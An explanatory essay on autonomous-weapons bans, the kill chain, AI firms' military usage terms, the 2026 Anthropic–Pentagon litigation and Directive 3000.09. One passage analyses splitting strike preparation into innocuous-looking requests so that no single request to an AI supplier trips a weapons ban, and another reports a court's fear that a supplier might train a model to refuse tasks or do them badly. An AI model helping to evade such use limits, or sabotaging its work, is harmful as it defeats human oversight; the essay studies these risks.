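# Bans on Autonomous Weapons and the Division of Targeting into Steps

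## How a strike is prepared, and what counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Several AI companies forbid customers from using their models to build such weapons, some governments restrict the weapons, and diplomats at the United Nations have spent years working on a text that might become a treaty. Rules like these are usage bans, which forbid using a technology for a stated purpose, whether they appear in a company policy, a contract, a directive, a law or a treaty.

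The bans mostly concern the weapon and the moment of attack, but a strike takes a lot of preparation. Someone has to notice a possible target, work out what it is, follow it, decide that it matters more than other targets, pick an aircraft and check that the strike is legal. Most of this is reading, comparing and writing, and software can do much of it. If software did all of it, and an officer then looked at a single vehicle on a screen and clicked "approve", would the army have complied with a ban on autonomous weapons?

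Under the usual definitions, a strike complies with a ban on autonomous weapons if the operator's click actually determines which vehicle the weapon will hit. It is harder to say whether the ban then protects anything, and that depends on how militaries prepare strikes.

### The kill chain

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from looking for a target to striking it and judging the result. The steps are usually find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force's 2021 *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes each step in turn.

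*Find* starts with people deciding what to look for. Commanders set priorities, analysts choose areas to watch, and sensors then pick up something that meets the criteria, which is so far only a candidate for a closer look. To *fix* it, staff turn more sensors on it and combine the data (intelligence fusion) until they have identified and located it well enough to attack. To *track* it, they keep it in view. If they lose it, they have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

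In the *target* step, which has the most tasks, staff decide what effect they want, match aircraft and weapons to it, and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. They also get permission and check the planned attack against the law of war, the list of places that nobody may strike, and the rules of engagement, which are standing orders on when force is allowed. The Air Force warns that this step can be the longest of the six. In *engage*, someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator. In *assess*, staff use sensors to examine the result and recommend whether to attack again.

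The approval step, at which an authorized person accepts or rejects the strike, therefore comes late. By then the target has already been "identified, classified, located, and prioritized", in the Air Force's words. The person approving the strike starts from this earlier work, but can send it back.

The Air Force also applies the chain's six steps to airdrops and information operations. An analyst or a program working on the early steps could be helping to deliver supplies or to blow something up, and the task might look much the same.

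Preparing a strike can take days or minutes. In deliberate targeting, staff usually plan 72 to 96 hours ahead and write the target into an order that covers one day of air missions. About five such orders are in progress at any time, from one being assessed to one for which planners are still setting objectives. Dynamic targeting is for targets that are identified too late for the plan or whose circumstances change, and every step may have to be completed within minutes.

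According to the Air Force, the two kinds differ only in the timing of the steps. This seems to understate the difference a little, because the same publication lists many things that suffer when time is short, including coordination and the analysis of which weapon suits the target. Staff save time by working on several steps at once. When the aircraft that spots the target is itself armed, find and fix can happen almost together, and the strike may go ahead without a lengthy approval process, so some of the time saved comes from the step where a person approves or rejects the strike.

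The version that takes minutes may not be the exception. In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, the retired US brigadier general Mark Odom reports that in multiple large exercises army divisions uniformly dropped their planned targets on the day and struck whatever they found. They also didn't record the damage from the two kinds of strike separately, so they couldn't tell which process had produced which result. Exercises aren't wars, and Odom is writing about how a division should organize its staff. Still, anyone who drafts a rule about human judgment with four days of staff work in mind may be planning for the wrong case.

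### What the definition takes in

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, explains the phrase "without further human action" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then trigger the attack when they detect something that fits a "target profile", a general description such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. That person doesn't choose, and probably won't know, which particular object will trigger the attack, or exactly when and where.

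A weapon can qualify as autonomous without using AI. Landmines qualify, as do some of the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. A drone that only flies itself does not qualify, and neither does a missile that locks on to a target someone has already defined.

A decision-support system is software that gives people information or recommendations for a decision they formally make themselves. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare these systems with autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Decision-support software can describe (flag a relevant report), forecast (predict where troops will go) or recommend (suggest which target to attack first). Militaries use it in almost every phase of targeting, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage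 afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon operates only in the attack phase.

Blanchard and Bruun see the consequences of an error as the crucial difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. How well that person serves as a safeguard depends on whether they can notice the mistake, which the definition of decision support does not cover.

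People often describe the human role by its place in a loop. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon can't attack until a person acts. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans *out of* the loop, nobody steps in after activation. The last two kinds count as autonomous under the ICRC's definition because they can attack without a person's input. The ICRC notes that almost all autonomous weapons in use today have a human supervisor, though mines are the exception.

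Saying that a person is "in the loop" specifies where they stand in the sequence, but not what they know or how long they have, so it is a weaker assurance than it sounds. The phrase applies both to an officer who spends an afternoon with the raw intelligence and to one who gets ten seconds with a summary.

### The same software on both sides of the line

You often can't tell from a piece of software alone whether it belongs to an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* makes this point about automatic target recognition, software that detects likely targets in sensor data. The same type of software can become the core of an autonomous weapon when connected to a weapon's controls, but is decision support when connected to an analyst's screen.

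A change of mode may be enough to make the Patriot air-defense missile an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun explain that in manual mode the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. They conclude that a system's function can depend on its configuration, rules of engagement and chain of command, and they want policymakers to pay attention to whether software is connected to a weapon at all.

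The US Army is now testing such connections. DefenseScoop's *Army tests autonomous strike drone featuring AI-enabled targeting capabilities* covers an exercise of the 101st Airborne Division with Lumberjack, a one-way attack drone made by Northrop Grumman. The company demonstrated the drone detecting targets autonomously via the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting. Maven is normally an example of decision support, but whether it still was in this exercise depends on who or what decided on the drone's target after the detection.

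In September 2026, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons said that the group's working definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function, according to a UN transcript made by speech recognition. By that definition, a Patriot battery would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even when its crew fires every missile by hand. The definition is less helpful for software with no weapon attached, such as a program that compares photographs of vehicles, because the software can't attack anything until somebody connects it to a weapon.

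The word "selects" raises a further difficulty. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that selecting a target has many stages, and that people perform some of them even for a truly autonomous weapon. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. People decided that active enemy radars are lawful targets, compiled the library of radar signals, and set how closely a signal must match it. The Harpy then finds a particular radar and attacks it without human involvement.

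Sari classifies a weapon as autonomous if a person chose only the kind of object to attack, not the specific object. This is the most workable test proposed, but it has an awkward result. The Harpy counts as autonomous even though people did much of the analysis, while a system whose software did nearly all of the analysis does not, as long as a person makes the final choice of target.

### One strike in seven requests

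Here is a made-up strike on one vehicle, divided into seven requests to software. Over a few days, the requests might all go to one AI model or to several products from different suppliers. An officer approves the strike after the legal summary and before the instructions to the drone.

| Request | Where it falls in the kill chain | A civilian task much like it |
|---|---|---|
| Translate an intercepted call | Find | Translating a recording for a court |
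| Match the vehicle across two images | Fix | Checking an insurance claim |
| Summarize where it stops each day | Fix and track | Managing a fleet of vans |
| Rank it against forty others | Before the target step | Sorting sales leads |
| Choose among available aircraft | Target | Dispatching couriers |
| Draft the legal summary | Target | Writing a paralegal's memo |
| Turn the approved order into instructions for a drone | Engage | Planning a survey flight |

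Everything before the approval is decision support. Neither the translation nor the ranking selects or attacks anything. Only the instructions to the drone could produce an autonomous weapon. If they direct the drone to the vehicle that the officer approved, a person has selected the target, but if they send it to search an area for vehicles of that type, the drone will select the target.

Influence over the outcome is spread quite differently, and the ranking may well have more than anything else in the table, since it narrows forty-one vehicles to the one shown to the officer. Blanchard and Bruun observe that in real systems, too, software that prioritizes targets affects which ones the user sees and concentrates on.

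An error in an early step also carries into the later ones. Suppose the image match is wrong, and the two pictures show two similar vehicles. The summary of daily stops then mixes the movements of both, so the ranking scores a vehicle that doesn't exist and the legal summary describes it. Each of the later requests may be carried out competently, given the material supplied. The officer gets a tidy file that doesn't show there were two vehicles, a fact that would have stopped the strike, because nobody has rechecked the image comparison made several requests earlier.

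### What decomposition can mean

Decomposition means dividing the targeting process into tasks that are each handled or requested separately. It need not be a trick, because an army could arrive at those seven requests in very different ways.

The most common reason for dividing targeting into steps is surely ordinary division of labor. The U.S. Air Force says that targeting belongs to no single specialty, and lists planners, operators, intelligence staff and military lawyers among the people it needs. Work on targeting software is also divided. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how two bodies shared the running of Maven from 2022 until a Pentagon memo of March 2026 ordered a change. The Pentagon's AI office managed the functions that deal with text, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handled the imagery work,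 including the models that interpret pictures. There's no reason to see this bureaucratic arrangement as evasion, but it does mean that someone working on one part may never see the strike to which it contributes.

Decomposition can also gradually reduce human influence. An army gives the translation to software because it is short of linguists, then the image matching because there are too many images, then the ranking because analysts can't keep up with the matches. Each change is sensible by itself, and no one decides to remove human judgment, meaning a person's own assessment, able to change the outcome, of whether, whom and how to attack. But the officer who still formally approves the strike has less and less information that doesn't come from a machine, and may become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver". *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Article 36, a group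 that campaigns for limits on weapons, proposes rules to stop AI-driven systems from serving as the primary basis for life and death decisions. This proposal fits the case better than a ban on autonomous weapons does, since it would require asking what the officer's decision was based on, not only whether the officer approved the strike.

Someone who knows that a supplier forbids work on autonomous weapons could also deliberately divide the job so that no single request mentions a weapon. Or a government could keep a person in the process just so that the weapon falls outside the definition. In the Lieber Institute essay, Sari sees this danger in the UN draft and wants "select" read broadly, so that a nominal human contribution to one function can't take a weapon outside the rules. Sari raises this as a risk in the drafting and doesn't accuse any government of having done it. Deliberate avoidance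 would be hard to spot from the requests alone, because the staff officer with a backlog and one hiding the purpose of the work could send the same seven requests, word for word.

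## What AI companies' policies and contracts forbid

An officer who sends any of those seven requests to a commercial AI model has to follow the terms on which the company supplied it. The relevant terms on weapons are only a sentence or two long, so a single adverb can decide what they forbid. In 2026, one such sentence helped set off a legal fight between the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

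### The wording on weapons

Anthropic has separate rules for the public and for the military. Its *Usage Policy* applies to ordinary customers, but lets the company agree on different restrictions with a government if the company judges them adequate. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded the wording of the policy's weapons clause in April on its page *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026).

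The military's version is looser. In January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to a ruling in the dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

OpenAI has published a list of "red lines" and some of its contract with the US Department of War. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces the list, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes the published part of the contract.

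| Text | What it forbids | What it names | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public policy | Work on weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life" | A thing, and the making of it | Covers making or acquiring weapons |
| Anthropic, military policy | "Lethal autonomous warfare" | A way of fighting | "Lethal", "autonomous" |
| Anthropic, public statements | Use in fully autonomous weapons | A weapon | "Fully" |
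| OpenAI, red line | Directing autonomous weapons systems | A function | No further qualifier |
| OpenAI, contract | Directing autonomous weapons | A function | "Independently", and only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| OpenAI, contract | Taking over other high-stakes decisions | A decision | Only decisions that require human approval |

Anthropic's public clause on weapons applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous, so it covers rifles as well as armed robots. But it concerns making or acquiring weapons, so choosing a target for a missile that an army already owns seems to fall outside it.

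The military clause is less clear. "Lethal autonomous warfare" could mean the use of autonomous weapons, or a whole kill chain run by software, even if no single weapon in it is autonomous. Anthropic's public statements suggest the first reading. According to the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the company's position is that Claude is not ready for "fully autonomous lethal weapons". In a public statement on February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets.

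The word "fully" could exempt most autonomous weapons in use today, because almost all of them have a human supervisor. An automatic ship's gun supervised by a sailor, for example, may not be fully autonomous in Amodei's sense.

OpenAI's red line has no such adverb, but its contract has two large qualifiers. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and forbids using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The blogger drew337494, in *Perfectly Transparent*, calls this a commitment to "not-quite prohibiting" these uses, which seems fair. If an officer has approved a strike and the model then directs the drone, the Pentagon could argue that the model isn't directing it independently.

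The second qualifier matters more because it means the clause forbids only what another rule already forbids, and one of those rules is the Pentagon's own policy. If the Pentagon relaxed that policy, the contract would permit more with no change to its wording. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that OpenAI appears to be wrong in believing that its contract locks in today's law on autonomous weapons. They rely on the published wording, Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law. At most, the clause seems to let OpenAI complain of a breach of contract when the Pentagon breaks rules that already bind it.

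OpenAI supplements the clause with technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone, and the company runs its own safety software, including classifiers that check for breaches of the red lines. Keeping the model off the drone makes it hard to use inside a weapon that has to work without a connection, but an analyst can still use it through the cloud to translate the intercept, match the images or rank the vehicles.

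### The July 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence, and the prototypes became the basis for AI tools that now run on the Pentagon's classified networks. All four agreements also provide for the company and the military to share information with each other.

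So the companies did more than sell finished software. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow whom Biddle interviewed, thinks the terms show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The purpose quoted above is much more general, and the redactions make it hard to tell how much of the work concerned targeting. But "military decision making" could easily include targeting.

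Anthropic therefore had both a contract to improve military decisions and a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The two are compatible because the contract pays for software that helps an officer decide, while the ban excludes software that decides in the officer's place. The Pentagon did not object to the ban at first. According to the district court, the department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force.

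Less is public about the terms for Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but removed the pledge from its AI Principles in February 2025. The Intercept obtained one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, and in September 2026 it was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts. Since January 2026, a Pentagon memo has required every contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" term, so new agreements with Google or xAI should include it, regardless of what the companies' public policies forbid.

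Companies and their staff don't always agree on what to forbid. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the concerns Anthropic did. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

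### How the dispute unfolded

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. According to the district court, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, but not the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

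A military operation then complicated the talks. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael later complained in court papers that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology during an operation in a comment to a software vendor. The court's account does not name the operation. The court found nothing in the record to show whether the executive had doubted Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

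This episode is weak evidence about the ban itself. Michael described the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, so nobody was alleging that the military had broken them. The Pentagon seems to have worried that a supplier might ask questions at all during a war.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what is needed for national security. The judge in California later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

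Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the same time.

The formal designation is dated March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

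### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on March 9, filing in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Both let the government exclude a supplier that poses a "supply-chain risk", a power Congress created with sabotage and similar threats in mind. Anthropic was still the only American company designated a supply-chain risk in September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

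In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic didn't meet that definition. She also noted that the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the military was running it. Her final order set aside the designation and the ban on dealing with Anthropic and barred the government from enforcing its directives, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

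The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, citing an "active military conflict". On September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

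The two courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws, but also because they trusted the Pentagon to different degrees. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model, found none, and concluded that the stated reason was a pretext. The majority in Washington found the fear reasonable and left it to the secretary to balance the risks of a new technology. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind.

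Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still undecided on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed the March injunction. The appeals court there paused that case to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and the case remained open in October.

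Going into December 2026, the government may not enforce the general boycott or the designation that Lin set aside, but the other designation stands, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defense work. Both cases concern what the government may do to a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and neither settles which uses of Claude would count as lethal autonomous warfare.

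### Who should decide what the model is used for

The Pentagon's main argument is that a company that forbids a lawful use is taking a decision that belongs to the public. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts determine what is lawful. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

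Anthropic responds that it wasn't trying to command the military. In his February statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic was declining to supply its technology for two uses, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if that was unacceptable.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline government business. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. With those points accepted, the remaining disagreement is over whether a company may sell to the military on a condition, and what the government may do to a company that insists on one.

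The Pentagon also worries that a company's conditions might endanger troops in an emergency. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. A crew under missile attack should not have to wait for a company to answer the phone. Thayer argues more generally that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of critical software creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

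The example may count less against Anthropic than Michael supposed. An exception would have loosened the ban, because without one the use is forbidden. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations. Once the military is running a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the military's prompts. The ban is therefore only a contractual promise, and a crew in an emergency could break it and argue about the breach later.

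Anthropic's lack of access doesn't fully answer Katsas's worry, which was different. Even without a switch, a company could train its next model to refuse certain tasks or do them badly. Anthropic replies that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new model before approving it, though testing might miss a well-hidden flaw. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same suspicion could fall on any supplier with views about how the military should use its products. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

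Anthropic defends its limits on grounds of both values and reliability. It told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. Amodei told Michael in the emails that Claude could not conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. The Pentagon replies that it must be the one to judge which functions are safe for its AI tools. Each side knows something the other doesn't, since Anthropic has seen how Claude behaves in training and the military knows its weapons and the conditions in which they operate.

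The reliability argument for the ban would no longer hold if a later Claude made fewer mistakes than a trained analyst. Anthropic would then have to lift the ban or defend it on other grounds.

The argument also applies to uses the ban doesn't cover. If Claude confuses similar vehicles too often to be allowed to fire at them, it will confuse them just as often when it matches photographs for an analyst, yet Anthropic's military policy permits intelligence analysis. Presumably the company expects a person to catch the mistake before anyone fires.

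## What government directives, bills and treaty drafts forbid

In the US military, the main rule meant to keep a person in a position to catch such a mistake is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 text was still current in spring 2026. Under the directive, the Pentagon may build and use autonomous weapons as long as they meet certain standards and, in many cases, senior officials approve them. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every strike.

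### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

This sentence is mostly a rule for weapon designers. It governs what a weapon must make possible, so a commander who barely thinks before using a well-designed weapon hasn't violated it. Other parts of the directive partly address the commander's conduct. Whoever authorizes or operates the weapon must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, and the armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment.

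The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "operating state", but not "human judgment" or "appropriate levels". The US government explained in 2018 that the vagueness is intentional, because the right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and between functions of one weapon. It added that judgment doesn't require manual control, and that a person can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. On that reading, a commander who sends a drone to search a valley for tanks for an hour may have exercised enough judgment without seeing any tanks.

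Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version, and gave this phrase as an example. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) also noted that the wording hadn't changed, and described it as a centerpiece of the American position at the UN. I suspect the phrase has lasted partly because it is vague and so commits the Pentagon to very little in any particular case.

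### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon in almost the usual way, and a weapon counts as autonomous even if a human supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not.

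Some autonomous weapons don't need senior approval, as these examples show.

| Example | Status under the directive | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| A drone sent to hit one truck that an officer picked | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| A drone sent to search an area for that model of truck | Autonomous | Needed |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Autonomous | Not needed |
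| A device that chooses vehicles and stalls their engines by radio waves | Autonomous | Not needed |
| A program that ranks trucks on an analyst's screen | Not a weapon system | Directive doesn't apply |

The ship's gun is exempt because it defends a crewed vessel against objects that arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for people to handle one by one. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels have a similar exemption. Both exemptions cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, and an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets for lethal force gets no exemption.

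When a weapon does need approval, three senior officials must give it before formal development begins, and three must give it again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The officials have to verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target, and that the weapon will stop or get further input from its operator if it can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon whose algorithms or targets later change substantially needs approval again.

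These reviews come at fixed points in a weapon's development. Formal development starts only after an early design phase, and "fielding" means operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. So soldiers could apparently try out a prototype in an exercise before any senior Pentagon official had reviewed it or checked that it allowed for human judgment. The requirement to allow for that judgment would still apply, because the directive covers testing too.

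The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review and its procedures in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver doesn't cover the requirement that the weapon allow for human judgment.

### Where decision-support software stands

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the targets the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to its target. These tasks cover most of the find, fix, track and engage steps of the kill chain. The operator only has to keep control of selecting the individual target or specific group of targets.

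The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", but it lets software identify *potential* targets. The difference is whether somebody has decided to attack. This distinction makes sense legally, but it is slight in practice if the operator sees one potential target with a high score beside it and has a few seconds to respond.

Software that isn't part of a weapon gets even less attention. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it doesn't cover a program that only ranks vehicles for an analyst, however strongly the ranking influences the choice. Relevant personnel must be able to audit a weapon's data sources, which could apply to the ranking if it feeds directly into a weapon. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, require staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with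 any AI, but no senior review enforces that principle for decision-support software.

In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make the assessment it reserves to the operator. If an AI agent takes the top vehicle from the list and sends it to a drone, which attacks, no operator has selected that vehicle, so the arrangement can't be semi-autonomous. Whether the agent and the drone together make up one "weapon system" is less clear, because the directive only refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary for that term. If they do, the system is autonomous and probably needs senior approval. If they don't, the Pentagon could treat the drone as an ordinary weapon and the agent as a planning tool.

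The directive's wording also matters for OpenAI's contract, which restricts directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control". The directive doesn't use the phrase "human control". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a duty to allow for human judgment is weaker than a requirement for human control, and that the contract's restriction therefore rarely applies.

### The January 2026 memo

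In a memo to the Pentagon's leadership on January 9, 2026, Hegseth set out a strategy to make the Department of War an "AI-first" fighting force, starting with seven projects (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

That phrase could mean that the agents advise people at every step up to and including the attack, or that they carry out some of the steps themselves. The words "decision support" suggest the first reading, but "execution" allows the second. Under the directive, the agents would be outside the rules on the first reading and part of an autonomous weapon on the second.

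Hegseth also ordered that the department use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had until early July to add the "any lawful use" term to AI contracts. This part of the memo concerns restrictions set by suppliers. It doesn't change the military's own rules, so an autonomous weapon that needed senior approval before the memo still needed it afterward.

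Did the memo weaken the requirement of human judgment? Hegseth mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment anywhere in its six pages, and the plainest reading is that the directive stayed in force. Those who think the memo weakened it have to rely on more general instructions, but some of these are strong:

- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive "non-statutory requirements". The directive is Pentagon policy and not a statute, and the memo has no exception for weapons.
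- The Pentagon's AI office must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo.
- Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where staff must eliminate obstacles. The directive depends on testing to show that a weapon behaves as its commander intends.
- New AI models should reach the troops within 30 days of their public release. If a weapon relied on such a model, an update could require new tests, and a substantial change could require a new senior review.

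The board seems the most important of these. The directive's own waiver requires an urgent military need and the deputy secretary's agreement, and it leaves in place the duty to allow for human judgment. As written, the board's power has no such limits, so the memo makes it possible to set that duty aside for a particular weapon without rewriting the directive. This does not show that anyone has done so, and an official who tried would have to explain why a rule about human judgment is a bureaucratic barrier.

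Three years before the memo, Human Rights Watch described the directive as a policy that lets the United States develop autonomous weapons as long as it follows existing law, Pentagon processes and ethical principles. That description is still accurate, but the memo weakens some of these conditions. Hegseth's board can waive processes, and the AI office has to revise guidance to fit the strategy. The memo leaves only the existing-law condition unchanged, and existing law doesn't require a person to select each target.

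### What Congress has added

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report what it does. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The fiscal 2025 act added an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires notice of any waiver issued under the directive.

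These duties make it harder to drop the human-judgment requirement quietly, but they don't prevent it. The last of them may also not cover waivers made under the January memo. If the Barrier Removal Board waived part of the directive on its own authority, the Pentagon might argue that this wasn't a waiver "under" the directive and that it didn't have to tell Congress.

The defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 has brought further proposals on autonomous weapons, including an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly. A statute would be harder to set aside than the directive, because the board can waive only requirements that aren't in statute. If Congress turned the directive's central sentence into law, the law would protect the operator's decision to select a target but would not cover the translation, image matching and ranking that came before it. To cover those steps, Congress would have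 to regulate decision-support software by name or specify what the operator must know before selecting a target.

### The UN group's characterization

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts, made up of the treaty's member states, spent 2024 to 2026 writing "elements" of a possible instrument. The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly. It adopted a final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister said 128 states joined the consensus.

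Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technical parts that, with no human operator stepping in, can identify, select and engage a target. A system counts as one even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or uses it only to destroy objects.

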